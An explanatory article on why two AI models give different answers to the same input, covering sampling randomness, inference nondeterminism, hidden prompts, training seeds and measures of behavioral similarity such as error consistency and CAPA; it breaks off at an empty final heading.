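# Explaining why different AI models disagree on the same input

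## What can make two AI models answer the same input differently?

Two AI models often answer the same input differently. A *disagreement* is a difference between the answers, or the answer probabilities, that two models give to the same input. Researchers study why models disagree to learn what a change in training did to a model, to catch behavior that nobody thought to test for, and to work out how far one model can be used to check another. Most of this work concerns language models, which take in and produce text, though some methods began with image classifiers.

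One example is a question that spread on social media in February 2026. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash a short distance away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a version with a distance of 100 meters to two OpenAI models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, whose names give their approximate size in billions of weights. The smaller model preferred "Walk" on all six phrasings, while the larger one preferred "Drive" on all six.

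A commentator named Hay, on an IBM page, suggested that a model can give the walking answer if it has never seen this kind of question, and that the models that fail tend to be small or to have their "thinking" mode switched off. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, blame the conspicuous number in the question, which they say keeps the model from using a fact it could supply if asked directly. These explanations are all plausible, but they concern different things (training data, model size, settings at the time of use, and what happens during the computation). Telling them apart requires some idea of how a language model gets from a question to an answer.

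### From the question to the answer

A language model first splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer has two parts: an attention module, which moves information from one position in the text to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. Each part adds its output to what was already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step for layer ℓ, leaving out some rescaling, as

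h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

where h(ℓ) holds the model's *activations*: for each position in the text, the vector of numbers that the model has computed by that layer.

From the activations at the last position the model computes one score for every token that could come next. These scores are the *logits*. A formula called the softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

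p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

T is the *temperature*, which the user or provider sets. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it more evenly across the tokens. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. Because each token depends on the earlier ones, a different draw near the start can change the whole answer.

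Li and colleagues measured the model's preference from its probabilities instead of sampling answers. They appended a fixed marker, "Final:", to the question and computed the score s = log p(WALK) − log p(DRIVE), so a positive value favors walking. If each word is a single token and the temperature is 1, the sum in the softmax cancels and s is the difference between the two logits. GPT-OSS-120B averaged −2.4 over the six phrasings, which makes "Drive" about eleven times as probable as "Walk". If those two words were the only options, random sampling would still produce "Walk" about one time in twelve at a temperature of 1, or one time in thirty at 0.7. So a model that clearly prefers the right answer will sometimes give the wrong one. The score also describes an immediate answer, and a model that writes out some reasoning first may answer differently.

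### Where the weights come from

The layers process an input according to the model's *weights*, the numbers inside Attn and MLP. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them step by step to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from what the developer asked for. After training, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model.

Training has several stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token in very large collections of text. The result is a *base model*, which continues text in a likely way, so it might follow a question about a car wash with more questions about car washes instead of an answer. All later training is called *post-training*. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate example answers. In *preference optimization*, people or other models pick the best of two or more answers, and training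 makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they picked.

Some developers also write down how the model should behave in a model specification, which Anthropic defines as the behavioral guidelines that developers train a language model to follow. It includes principles such as being helpful or assuming good intentions. A specification affects a model only through training, for instance through the examples the developer selects and the preferences the raters express.

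### The candidate causes

Chance is the simplest explanation, and it enters in two places. One is the random draw of tokens when a model answers. Opper AI's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* began with a single call to each model, but one call can't show whether a model favors the answer "drive" or just happened to draw it. The other is training, where a number called the *seed* fixes the random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Two runs with the same recipe and different seeds produce different models.

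The models' training data may also differ. One model may have learned from more text about errands by car, or from example answers that recommend a healthy walk. The training objective is another possible cause. Developers may reward different qualities in an answer or write different specifications. Even with the same specification, two training runs may produce models that behave differently if the specification is loose enough to allow it.

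Besides data and objective, models differ in size and architecture, and a developer can alter a finished model without training it further. One such change is quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision. *AutoDiff* (Woo, 2025) lists it, along with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward), as a reason why models with the same architecture diverge. Sometimes the models simply received different inputs, because chat products usually put hidden instructions before the user's question, and these can differ between products.

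The remaining candidate, different internal computation, is unlike the others because it is present in every disagreement except those caused by sampling. Apart from hardware rounding effects, a model with fixed weights computes the same logits whenever it receives the same input. If two models assign different probabilities to "Walk", their computations must therefore differ somewhere, but that alone does not explain why the models disagree.

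A difference in computation explains a disagreement once someone can say where the two models' computations diverge and what each does there. This explanation is compatible with one based on training data or objective, because data and objective affect the answer only through the computation. Training data changes weights, which change activations, which change logits. For example, "this model saw few texts about car washes" describes a model's history, and "in this model the short distance outweighs the need for the car" describes its mechanism. Both can be true, and the first may well be the reason for the second.

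Differences in two models' outputs don't always correspond to differences in their activations. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) distinguish functional similarity (more plainly, *behavioral similarity*), which is how alike two models' outputs are, from representational similarity, which is how alike their activations are. They point out that when outputs differ, the activations must differ at some layer unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. But two models can reach the same answer through different internal computations, so agreement is weak evidence that they share a mechanism.

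### What an explanation has to explain

Someone who asks why the two GPT-OSS models disagree may be asking about this one question or about a tendency that shows up over hundreds of questions. Research on internal mechanisms has the same split. Barez and colleagues describe one line of work that traces how a model reaches its decision on a particular query, and another that looks for the components behind a capability defined by a whole dataset of queries. Explaining one does not explain the other, because a tendency that holds on average may have played no part in a given answer, and a single answer may be due to a quirk of wording.

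A single answer can also be ambiguous, and only further inputs can resolve the ambiguity. In an example from Li and colleagues, a model could answer "Drive" because its computation registers that the car must be at the car wash, or merely because it favors driving whenever a question offers the choice. The original question can't distinguish these two models. If the errand changes to buying a gift card at the car wash, the first model should switch to "Walk", while the second still answers "Drive". The disagreement between GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B is thus compatible with at least two explanations of the larger model's answer, including one in which it favors driving without registering that the car must be there.

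The gift card example is a small experiment that can separate a cause from an association, because it changes one thing and holds the rest fixed to see whether the answer changes. The two GPT-OSS models differ in size, but they also come from separate training runs and may differ in ways that OpenAI has not described. To show that size is responsible for a disagreement, someone would have to train models that differ only in size. Testing whether particular documents are responsible would likewise require training again without them. If one model's activations contain information about where the car is and the other's do not, that difference is only associated with the disagreement until a researcher changes those activations and the answer flips, which is evidence of a cause. Barez and colleagues caution that even this kind of intervention can disturb several things at once and produce the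 expected answer by an unintended path.

Models can be asked to explain their answers, but Barez and colleagues warn that such self-explanations can be plausible and still unfaithful to what happened inside the model. On a page from Opper AI, for example, Claude Opus 4.6's answer was to drive, with the explanation that walking there "would defeat the purpose". That is a good reason to drive, but it may have had nothing to do with the computation that produced the answer.

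### What each kind of access allows

How far an investigation can go depends heavily on what the developer makes available. With most leading commercial models, outsiders can do little more than send text and read the answers. They can still compare models from competing companies, repeat a question until the answer frequencies settle, and edit the question, as in the gift-card case. They can also search for patterns. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a method that collects two models' answers to a shared set of prompts and has a third language model propose how the two differ in general.

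When models answer in free text, someone has to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. At scale, researchers usually give this task to a *language model as judge*, a model that receives the question, the answer and a grading instruction, and returns a label or a score. The judge that Wu and colleagues use picks one of five labels, which distinguish, for example, answers that miss the problem from answers that identify it and go along anyway. The verdict is itself a model output that depends on the grading instruction, and judging errors can create false disagreements or hide real ones. Li and colleagues advise grading each version of a question on its own terms, since a judge that has read about the missing car may still require a car when the errand is a gift card.

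With access to a model's logits, or to the probabilities computed from them, one run gives the exact probability of the next token, which would otherwise have to be estimated from many sampled answers. This access also reveals changes too small to alter any answer. *Diff Mining* (2026) records two models' logits on ordinary text and condenses the differences into a short list of informative tokens. The method relies on the idea that further training can leave traces in the logits even on text unrelated to the new behavior.

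A researcher who has a model's weights can compute every activation, change activations in the middle of a run, or train the model further. Models whose weights anyone can download, such as the two GPT-OSS models, are called *open-weight*. The weights contain no record of the training that produced them. To tie a disagreement to particular documents, a researcher also needs the training data. Testing that link firmly requires training again, which for a large model costs more than most research groups can pay. Few models are open enough for this kind of work. Pythia, a family of models that Barez and colleagues cite, comes with a public training corpus and copies saved at intermediate points of training, so researchers can also see when a behavior appeared.

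### The term "model diffing"

Much of the literature on comparing models is called *model diffing*. The term comes from software, where a "diff" lists the lines that changed between two versions of a program. A reviewer who trusts the old version can read the diff and skip the rest. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of reviewing AI models like this to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018, and mentions later versions that other researchers developed independently. The phrase appeared in public in November 2019 in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a forum post by Evan Hubinger about the Clarity team's leader. A forum page titled *Model Diffing* credits that post with the phrase and Anthropic's interpretability team with making it popular. That team's 2024 note, *Sparse Crosscoders*, also introduced crosscoders,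 a tool for finding internal features that two models share or that only one of them has.

The analogy to code is loose. A programmer can usually understand a changed line of code, but fine-tuning can change billions of weights by tiny amounts, and a reader would learn nothing from a list of those changes. Hubinger's post therefore describes the aim as finding differences in terms of high-level concepts. Some writers have since reserved the term "model diffing" for internal changes that fine-tuning makes to a base model, while Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* applies it to differences in behavior between distinct models. In the broad sense, model diffing is any search for systematic differences between two models, in their outputs or their internals.

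## Is the disagreement more than chance?

A difference between two models is systematic only if it recurs when someone repeats the comparison. Random sampling can make a single model give different answers to the same input, so an investigator first needs to know how often each model does this.

### Disagreement within and between models

Suppose model A answers yes to a question 70% of the time and model B does so 60% of the time. If each answers once, the answers conflict when A's is yes and B's is no, or the reverse. The probability of that is

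0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46

Most of the 46% conflict rate between A and B comes from variation within each model. Two answers from A conflict with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, and two answers from B conflict with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, so B conflicts with itself more often than with A. The average within-model rate is 45%, so the difference between the models accounts for only one percentage point.

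That one point is the squared difference of the two rates. If A answers yes with probability p and B with probability q, subtracting the average within-model conflict from the between-model conflict gives

[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

which here is 0.1² = 0.01. With more than two possible answers, the excess is half the sum of the squared differences in probability. Squaring shrinks small gaps a lot, so counting conflicts is a poor way to find them. It works better to ask each model the question many times and compare the two rates directly. Even then, detecting a gap of 70% against 60% four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 350 answers from each model. A gap of 95% against 5% would be obvious after a handful.

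The calculation has to be done separately for each question. If A answers yes to one question 90% of the time and to another 10% of the time, and B has the opposite rates, both average 50% even though the excess disagreement on each question is 0.64.

Comparing models over a whole benchmark adds another kind of noise, because a different set of questions might have favored the other model. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calls this data noise and distinguishes it from prediction noise, the variation in a model's answers to the same question. Prediction noise was usually larger in Wang's comparisons of model pairs, and averaging over repeated answers reduces it. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 percentage points for the gap to be significant, if the analysis uses one answer per problem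 and ignores which problems each model solved. Comparing the models problem by problem, with averaged answers, lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

### Noise that remains at temperature zero

Runs of the same prompt on real servers often produce different answers even at a temperature of zero, when the software always picks the top-scoring token (greedy decoding) and so they should all match. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) collected 1,000 completions of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from a Qwen model with 235 billion weights at temperature zero, and found 80 different texts among them. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

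The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its code splits up long sums differently depending on the batch size. That size depends on how busy the server is, which users cannot see or control. The resulting changes in the logits are tiny and matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. But once one token differs, everything after it can change.

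Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant code so that batch size no longer affects the order of addition, and all 1,000 completions came out identical. The model ran slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in one test. SGLang, a program for serving models, soon added a deterministic mode based on this work, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes. The fix works within one type of GPU, the processor that runs the model. Results can still differ between types, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026).

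How much a model's output varies between computing setups depends a lot on how many digits the computation keeps. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran greedy decoding under twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. They included a reasoning model with 7 billion weights, which writes out long chains of thought before it answers. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, its accuracy on a small set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 points across the twelve setups. In the 32-bit format FP32, its accuracy did not vary. On the larger MATH500 set, the standard deviation in BF16 was about 1 point. The paper also gives the probabilities at a point where two runs diverged. In one run "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in the other "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. If two people test two such models on different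 machines, they could easily mistake this variation for a difference between the models.

### What the model actually received

Two answers are comparable only if both models received the same text. Serving software wraps each message in a *chat template*, a fixed pattern of markers for where each turn begins and ends. A provider can also add instructions, called a *system prompt*. Callers usually see neither, but the provider's reported input token count can reveal them. *AgentProv* (2026) compared reported counts with those expected from the official templates at 75 *endpoints*, individual providers' access points for open-weight models. The counts did not match at 44% of them, and some had hidden system prompts.

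Occasionally an endpoint runs a different model from the one it advertises. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) identifies models from one-word answers to questions such as "Name a sound". With forty answers, the method picks the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases. Parikh applied it to 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, and 92 matched the model they advertised. One endpoint that advertised Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was running Google's Gemma 4. Another fit its advertised model with reasoning turned off, and the other two mismatches remained unexplained.

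Added text turned up more often than the wrong model. For the question "What is today's date?", Grok 4.7's bill listed 1,247 input tokens and GPT-4o's listed 12. Differences in how the two models split text into tokens can't account for a hundredfold gap. Five other models gave the correct date with no extra tokens on the bill, so token counts can miss additions. In a test with fourteen models, even adding the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." changed the answers enough to lower Parikh's identification accuracy by 6 to 9 points.

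### Whether another wording would reverse it

Even when both models receive identical text, their disagreement may depend on how that text is worded. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, gave 16 models the same multiple-choice questions in several formats. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, they changed only the order of the options. Llama2-13B-Chat's accuracy barely changed, averaging 34.84% with a standard deviation of 0.42 points. Yet on 60.54% of the questions, it gave different answers for at least two of the orders, a share the paper calls *ambiguity*. Random sampling didn't cause these changes, because the procedure always took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability.

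Llama3-8B-Instruct was about as accurate, at 34.55%, but its ambiguity was only 31.03%. Comparing these two models under a single ordering of the options would probably show many disagreements, and a good share of them might disappear or reverse under another ordering.

As with sampling, an investigator can treat the format as a random draw, ask each question in several formats, and compare the conflict between models with the conflict within each. Ganesh and colleagues also define *self-consistency*, the probability that two randomly chosen formats lead to the same answer. One minus that probability can serve as the within-model conflict rate in the calculation above. Ambiguity is unsuitable here because adding formats can raise it but never lower it.

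### When the grading creates the difference

Grading adds its own noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two AI judges compared pairs of answers to ten questions under two instructions with the same meaning but different wording. Changing the wording reversed the judge's usual preference in 5 of the 20 cases.

A reference answer can also mislead. In *Doc2CI*, Ghaleb (2026) had 16 models write configuration files for continuous integration (CI), the automatic building and testing of software after each code change. The requests came from the official documentation of four CI services, and an automatic score measured how closely each model's file resembled the documentation's example. On 852 requests, at least one model's file was close to the example while another's was far from it. Ghaleb sampled 86 of these requests and examined by hand how the best file differed from the two worst.

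| Main reason for the gap | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Different completeness | 51 | Typically, the example was a short fragment, which one model reproduced while others wrote a whole file around it |
| Broken output | 18 | A low-scoring model produced a placeholder, prose or other invalid text |
| Faulty reference | 15 | The documentation's example was not a CI configuration |
| Valid alternative | 1 | Both files were valid and differed only in form |
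| Underdetermined request | 1 | The request allowed several correct files |

In one case the example was the single line "permissions: {}". GPT-4o wrote exactly that line and scored near 1, while two CodeLlama models put the same permission inside a full build file and scored near 0.

Ghaleb concludes that 68 of the 86 gaps reflect the benchmark or the completeness of the output rather than a difference in ability. That seems right, but it doesn't make the 51 completeness cases accidental. The prompt specified a "minimal" configuration, which could mean the shortest snippet or the smallest file that runs, and some models produced mostly one kind. For GitHub Actions, one of the four services, GPT-4o wrote fragments in 80% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 2%. This is a real difference in behavior, which the score counts as a difference in quality. In the 15 cases with a faulty reference, by contrast,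 the score measures resemblance to a file that no model should have produced. All these counts cover only the widest gaps, so milder disagreements may have a different mix of causes.

### The same recipe with a different seed

A disagreement that remains after all these checks is a real difference between these two models, but it may still have arisen by chance from the random seed used in training.

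Researchers use the term *predictive multiplicity* for models that have similar overall accuracy but conflict on individual inputs. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, credit the statistician Leo Breiman with one of the first descriptions, under the name "Rashomon effect". They explain that as long as models make errors, those errors can fall on different inputs. Two models that are each right 90% of the time never conflict if they make the same errors on the same inputs, but they conflict on 20% of inputs if their errors fall on entirely different ones. Models can differ in this way because the training data and objective don't determine which of them training produces, which is called *underspecification*.

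van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, measured the effect in language models. They added 45 training runs to the Pythia family, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Together with the original runs, that makes ten models per size. The seed changed the initial weights and the order and grouping of the training text, and everything else stayed the same. Accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks was mostly consistent from seed to seed. The exceptions were two runs at the largest size, both of which had sudden jumps in the loss during training.

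Individual answers were much less consistent. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each model's answers with those of the original run, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. By the end of training it was about 0.5. If two models spread their picks evenly over four options, they agree by chance on 25% of questions. A kappa of 0.5 then means they agree on 62.5% of questions and disagree on 37.5%.

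Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 medical image classifiers, 50 for each combination of dataset and architecture. Within each group of 50, only the random starting weights of the last layer differed. In the main experiments, all but two models were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best model in their group. Yet the share of test images on which the models in a group did not all agree ranged from 1.2%, for one architecture on blood cells, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasound.

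The 50% figure is less serious than it sounds, because only one of the 50 models has to disagree for an image to count as unstable, and the ultrasound test set contains only 156 images. The standard for "indistinguishable" was also lenient, since on so few images a model could be more than ten points less accurate than the best one and still pass. When Lockfisch and colleagues compared each model with the best one image by image, many fewer passed, including only 12% in one group of abdominal scans.

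Results from small models carry over only partly to large ones. Van der Wal and colleagues acknowledge the limited size of their models, and GPT-OSS-120B has nearly 300 times as many weights as their largest. Larger models make fewer errors on questions with a known answer, which leaves less room for disagreement. Lockfisch and colleagues compared a small and a large version of one architecture and found that the larger version's predictions were more stable where it was clearly more accurate, but stability hardly changed elsewhere. A kappa of 0.5, which comes from small models that often do little better than guess, is therefore probably too low for a leading model on an easy benchmark. This reason to expect more agreement doesn't apply to questions that remain hard or have no agreed answer. Seeds also still matter above 410 million weights. *PolyPythias* found fairly stable accuracy, but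 *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large swings in benchmark accuracy across eight seeds at 1.3 billion weights, with substantial variation even when only the initial weights changed.

### Recipes against seeds

To attribute disagreement to a change in training data, objective or method, a researcher has to show that models from different recipes disagree more than models from one recipe with different seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) treats repeated seeds as the control condition because they show how much results vary when the recipe stays the same. In that project, the variation between training runs was about twice as large as the error bar researchers usually quote.

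Comparing models that differ only in their pretraining seed can change the conclusion about why models disagree. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared patterns of refusals across 150 models with a billion weights each. The correlation between two models' patterns was 0.984 when they came from the same pretraining run, 0.811 when the pretraining seed differed, and 0.779 when the data recipe differed too. Most of the drop comes from the seed, but a researcher with only one model per recipe would have attributed it to the data.

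Few studies include the control of retraining the same model with different random seeds, mainly because of its cost. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports a single run for most configurations and three seeds only for the one most important to its conclusions. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) uses three seeds, but only for fine-tuning. Repeating only the later stages is cheaper, but it doesn't capture any variation caused by randomness in pretraining.

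For frontier models, the most capable ones, the test is rarely possible. A full pretraining run is too expensive for a developer to repeat just to measure chance, and outsiders have neither the data nor the code. Even a rerun with the original seed might not reproduce the original model. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites earlier work in which low-level differences in how hardware and software carried out the training caused about as much variation as a new seed. Models from two companies also differ in data, architecture and post-training, so training several seeds from each company would show only that the recipes differ as a whole. Repeatedly asking one model from each company the same questions under matched conditions can establish that these two models behave differently, but not that either company's recipe would produce the same behavior again.

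## How is the similarity of two models' behavior measured?

Repeating questions can show that two models differ, but telling whether one pair differs more than another requires a score of *behavioral similarity*. The simplest score is *raw agreement*, the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer. It requires no answer key, but it depends heavily on how accurate the models are.

When each question has one right answer, two models agree whenever both are right. Two models with 90% accuracy therefore agree on at least 80% of questions, while two models with 60% accuracy can agree on as few as 20%. If the models' accuracies differ, agreement also has a maximum below 100%, which is 70% for a model with 90% accuracy and one with 60%. So 75% agreement would be high for two 60% models and impossible for the other two pairs.

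Klabunde and colleagues describe a correction that rescales two models' disagreement between the minimum and maximum possible given their accuracies. This makes pairs of models easier to compare, but it doesn't show how much two models would agree if their errors were independent.

### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a score for this called *error consistency*. It records only whether each answer is right or wrong. If two models have accuracies a₁ and a₂ and their errors are independent, they will be both right or both wrong on a share of inputs equal to

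c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

If c_obs is the share on which this actually happens, error consistency is Cohen's kappa applied to right and wrong instead of to the answers themselves:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

For two models with 90% accuracy, c_exp is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they are both right or both wrong on 91% of inputs, κ is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. They would then both be wrong on 55 of 1,000 questions, compared with about 10 if their errors were independent.

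*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ in terms of copying. Suppose the second model copies the first one's result, right or wrong, with some probability, and otherwise succeeds or fails at random at its usual rate. If the two models are equally accurate, κ is the probability of copying. Copying half the time gives an agreement of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.91, as in the example.

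This reading does not hold when the models' accuracies differ. If a 60% model fails on every question that a 90% model fails on, they are both right or both wrong on 70% of questions, compared with 58% expected by chance, and κ is only 0.29. If one model makes no errors, κ is zero regardless of the other's errors, so κ is of little use on benchmarks that a model has nearly solved. Estimates of κ are also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues with a true value of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 inputs, and wider for models with very high or very low accuracy. When they reanalyzed published comparisons of image classifiers with people, they still found a gap between humans and machines, but many of the reported differences between classifiers were not statistically significant.

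Geirhos and colleagues wanted to know whether two systems use the same strategy. They found that the errors of sixteen image classifiers were more consistent with one another than people's errors were, while consistency between classifiers and people was close to zero in two of three experiments. They consider similar errors necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. For example, the sorting procedures Quicksort and Mergesort always return the same output but use different steps.

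### CAPA

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) aims to fix two defects in error consistency. First, the measure treats two different wrong answers as agreement. If the right answer is A and the models answer B and C, they count as consistent. Second, the measure ignores probabilities. Two models that give an option 49% and 51% can count as opposites, though they are almost identical, while models that give it 51% and 99% count as the same.

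Their replacement is *chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement*, or CAPA. For multiple-choice questions, its observed agreement is

c_obs = average over questions of Σ p₁(o) p₂(o)

where the sum runs over the options o, and p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities the two models give to each. This is how often the models would agree if each drew its answers at random from its own probabilities. The expected agreement is

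c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(n − 1)

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities the models give to the right option, and n is a question's number of options. The term 1/(n − 1) comes from an assumption that independent models would spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. CAPA then combines the two quantities with the same formula as error consistency.

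Goel and colleagues give an example with two questions, each with options A and B. The right answer is A on the first question and B on the second. One model gives option A a probability of 0.9 on the first and 0.8 on the second, and the other gives it 0.7 and 0.6. Both models are right on the first question and wrong on the second, so their error consistency is 1, the maximum. For CAPA, the observed agreement is 0.61 and the expected agreement is 0.505, so the score is 0.21.

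CAPA cannot explain a disagreement on one input. If the set contains a single two-option question, the averages p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the two models' probabilities on that question. The formulas for c_obs and c_exp are then identical, so the score is zero whenever it is defined. If "Walk" and "Drive" were the only answers to the car wash question, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B would score zero on it, and so would two models that both lean toward "Drive".

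CAPA measures how two models vary together across questions. With two options, c_obs − c_exp equals twice the covariance between the probabilities that the models give to the right answer. The score is high when the models do well on the same questions and badly on the same questions. With more than two options, a single question can produce a nonzero score, but only through the probability that both models place on the same wrong options.

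Identical models can therefore get a low score. If a model assigns 80% probability to the right answer on every two-option question, two copies of it have a CAPA of zero, because that probability doesn't vary between questions. If it assigns 80% to the right answer on half the questions and 20% on the rest, the copies score 0.36. So a low CAPA can mean that the models are unsure of their answers or perform equally well on every question, rather than that they behave differently.

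### Comparing answers to a single input

For one input, the natural comparison is between the two models' answer probabilities. Klabunde and colleagues name the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* as a common choice. If P and Q are the two sets of probabilities and M is their average, it is

JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL(P‖M) = Σ p log₂(p/m) measures how far P is from M. The divergence is 0 if the two models give every answer the same probability and 1 if they have no possible answer in common. GPT-OSS-120B preferred "Drive" by about 92% to 8%, counting only those two words. Against a model with the opposite preference, the divergence would be 0.59.

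The divergence gives more weight to a gap between two models' probabilities when the answer is rare. If one model says "Walk" 45% of the time and another says it 54% of the time, the divergence is about 0.006. If the rates are 1% and 10%, the gap is still nine points, but the divergence is about 0.032, more than five times as much. The excess conflict rate, which is the squared gap when there are two answers, is the same in both cases. An auditor who worries about an answer that should almost never appear will therefore prefer the divergence.

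Goel and colleagues decided against using the divergence for whole benchmarks because it doesn't adjust for accuracy. Two strong models have a low divergence simply because both put most of their probability on the right answers. This isn't a problem on a single input, where the aim is to measure how far apart the two models are. But the formula needs probabilities, which can be difficult in practice. If the divergence is estimated from sampled answers, it will almost never be exactly zero, even for two copies of one model, so it has to be compared with within-model variation, just as conflict rates do.

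### How often models make the same errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler score on a much larger scale. It measured how often two models picked the same wrong option when both got a question wrong. The data came from two public leaderboards, one run by the model-hosting company Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford University.

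They then ran a regression across all pairs of models, 60,726 on Hugging Face and 2,485 on HELM, to see which shared traits are associated with more shared errors. The table gives the main results. Its last four rows come from the regression, and the accuracy row compares two average models with two that are each one standard deviation more accurate.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
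| Questions | 12,032, most with ten options | 14,042, all with four options |
| Same wrong answer when both err | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Chance level | 0.127 | 0.333 |
| Change if the developer is the same | +0.066 | +0.022 |
| Change if the architecture is the same | +0.076 | not included |
| Change if both models are more accurate | +0.050 | +0.136 |
| Share of variation explained | 34% | 61% |

Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM were above the chance level. On HELM, accuracy mattered far more than having the same developer. Goel and colleagues saw a similar trend with CAPA in 130 models, even though they compared only models from different developers. They worry that this trend makes models less useful as checks on one another.

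Some pairs of models were almost indistinguishable. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of HELM questions, and on 99.87% of those they gave the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. Agreement this close suggests that they share weights or that the leaderboard's records contain an error, but it isn't possible to tell which from the answers alone.

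### Why the regression does not identify causes

Kim and colleagues compared finished models without varying how they were trained, so the coefficient for each trait in the regression may also reflect other traits that tend to accompany it. Models from one developer tend to share training data and post-training methods. Many models on Hugging Face are fine-tuned from someone else's base model, so models with the same architecture often started from the same trained weights. The coefficient of 0.076 therefore can't separate the effect of architecture from that of shared pretraining. More accurate models may also be larger, newer, or trained on more of the same text.

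The regression's estimates are probably also less precise than reported. A model that makes unusual errors affects every pair it belongs to, so the 60,726 pairs provide much less information than 60,726 independent observations would. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) accounts for this dependence in its own data by resampling whole models instead of pairs.

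Another problem, which Kim and colleagues point out, is that the chance level treats all wrong answers as equally likely to be chosen. Some may be closer to the truth, and more accurate models may prefer those. Suppose each HELM question has one tempting wrong option, which any model that errs picks 75% of the time, and two others that it picks 12.5% of the time each. When both err, two models that choose independently will pick the same wrong option with probability 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 0.59, nearly the 0.60 that Kim and colleagues observed. In that case, the shared errors would mostly reflect the questions rather than any special likeness between the two models.

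The same doubt applies to a result in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that failed on a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. That paper often attributes the overlap to an attractive wrong option. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a better baseline, which shuffles each model's wrong answers among the questions and so preserves any habit of favoring, say, the last option. But its comparison of GPT-4.1 with Claude models covered only 46 questions, too few to support firm conclusions.

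### Measurements from 2026

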